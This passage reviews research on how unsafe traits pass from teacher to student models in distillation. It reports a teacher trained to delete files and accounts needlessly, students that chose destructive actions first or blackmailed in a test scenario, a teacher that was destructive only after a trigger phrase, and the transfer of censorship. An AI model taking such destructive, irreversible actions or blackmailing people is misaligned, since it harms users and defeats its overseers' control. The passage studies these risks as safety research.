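Filtering may itself pass on information about the teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when gentler options would do. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged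 from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

Some of this came from the training format. The teacher's plans were short and went straight to an action, and students of a harmless teacher with the same style chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of tasks. In a longer test, where the models could investigate before acting, 33.9% of the biased student's attempts ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the harmless teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

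The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, and almost none of the harmless teacher's. Only 22 to 52 of the original 60 prompts still had a plan. The set of surviving prompts therefore depended on the teacher's bias. Dang and colleagues point out that an auditor who checked each plan separately could not detect such a signal, but they do not know whether the student learned from it. With larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the bias still transferred, so the transfer does not require heavy selection.

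A gap filter depends even more on the models, because it keeps a prompt only after comparing their responses. Even if every response selected from the hypothetical pool were excellent, too few would be refusals, and the student could still learn that an assistant almost always complies. Google DeepMind likewise lists the choice of prompts as a possible cause of odd behaviour, even with perfect responses. A developer should therefore inspect the whole selection as well as each example in it. Training a second student on another model's responses to the same prompts would help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the teacher.

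### Where traits did not transfer

A student does not always pick up a trait, even when the teacher clearly has it. Tang and Yen repeated their experiment with two teachers made from a Mistral model, whose harm avoidance differed by 27 points, nearly as much as the gap between the Qwen teachers. The Qwen student still showed a difference of about 14 points, but the difference was only 6 points for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Tang and Yen do not know why.

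In the replication, two smaller students did not pick up blackmail from Gemma 4. After training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in about 3%. The Llama result is weak evidence about that model's values, because the model often failed to respond coherently to the scenario. The Qwen model did engage with the scenario, and in one run it dismissed the compromising emails as personal. Traits that depend on a rare trigger also tend not to pass through text. Dang and colleagues' students learned nothing from a teacher that was destructive only after a particular phrase.

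The most prominent negative result concerns censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. They work for CTGT, a company that develops AI models for finance, and their report promotes a model made with a closely related method. CTGT therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such training is safe, though it published its test prompts, evaluation code and models.

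The test paired each question that is sensitive in China with a similar question about another country. One pair asks about the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judges from different American laboratories scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtracted the score for the second question from the score for the first. On 76 political pairs, the average differences were:

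| Model | Extra censorship on China |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 45.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training on DeepSeek's reasoning | −1.4 points |

The student became better at finance without becoming more censored. Pairing the questions makes this fairly convincing, because a model that avoided every difficult subject would not show a difference.

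CTGT's result appears to conflict with the replication, where a Qwen teacher's censorship passed to a Llama student through almost entirely unrelated prompts. But the Llama student was a small base model with no settled way of answering political questions, and it trained on a broad range of conversations. CTGT's student, GPT-OSS-120B, already answered such questions openly, and its financial reasoning data contained little that would change those answers. Either difference could explain the results. Alignment data resemble the broad conversations more than financial calculations, so a developer who filters such data by gap should not rely on CTGT's result.
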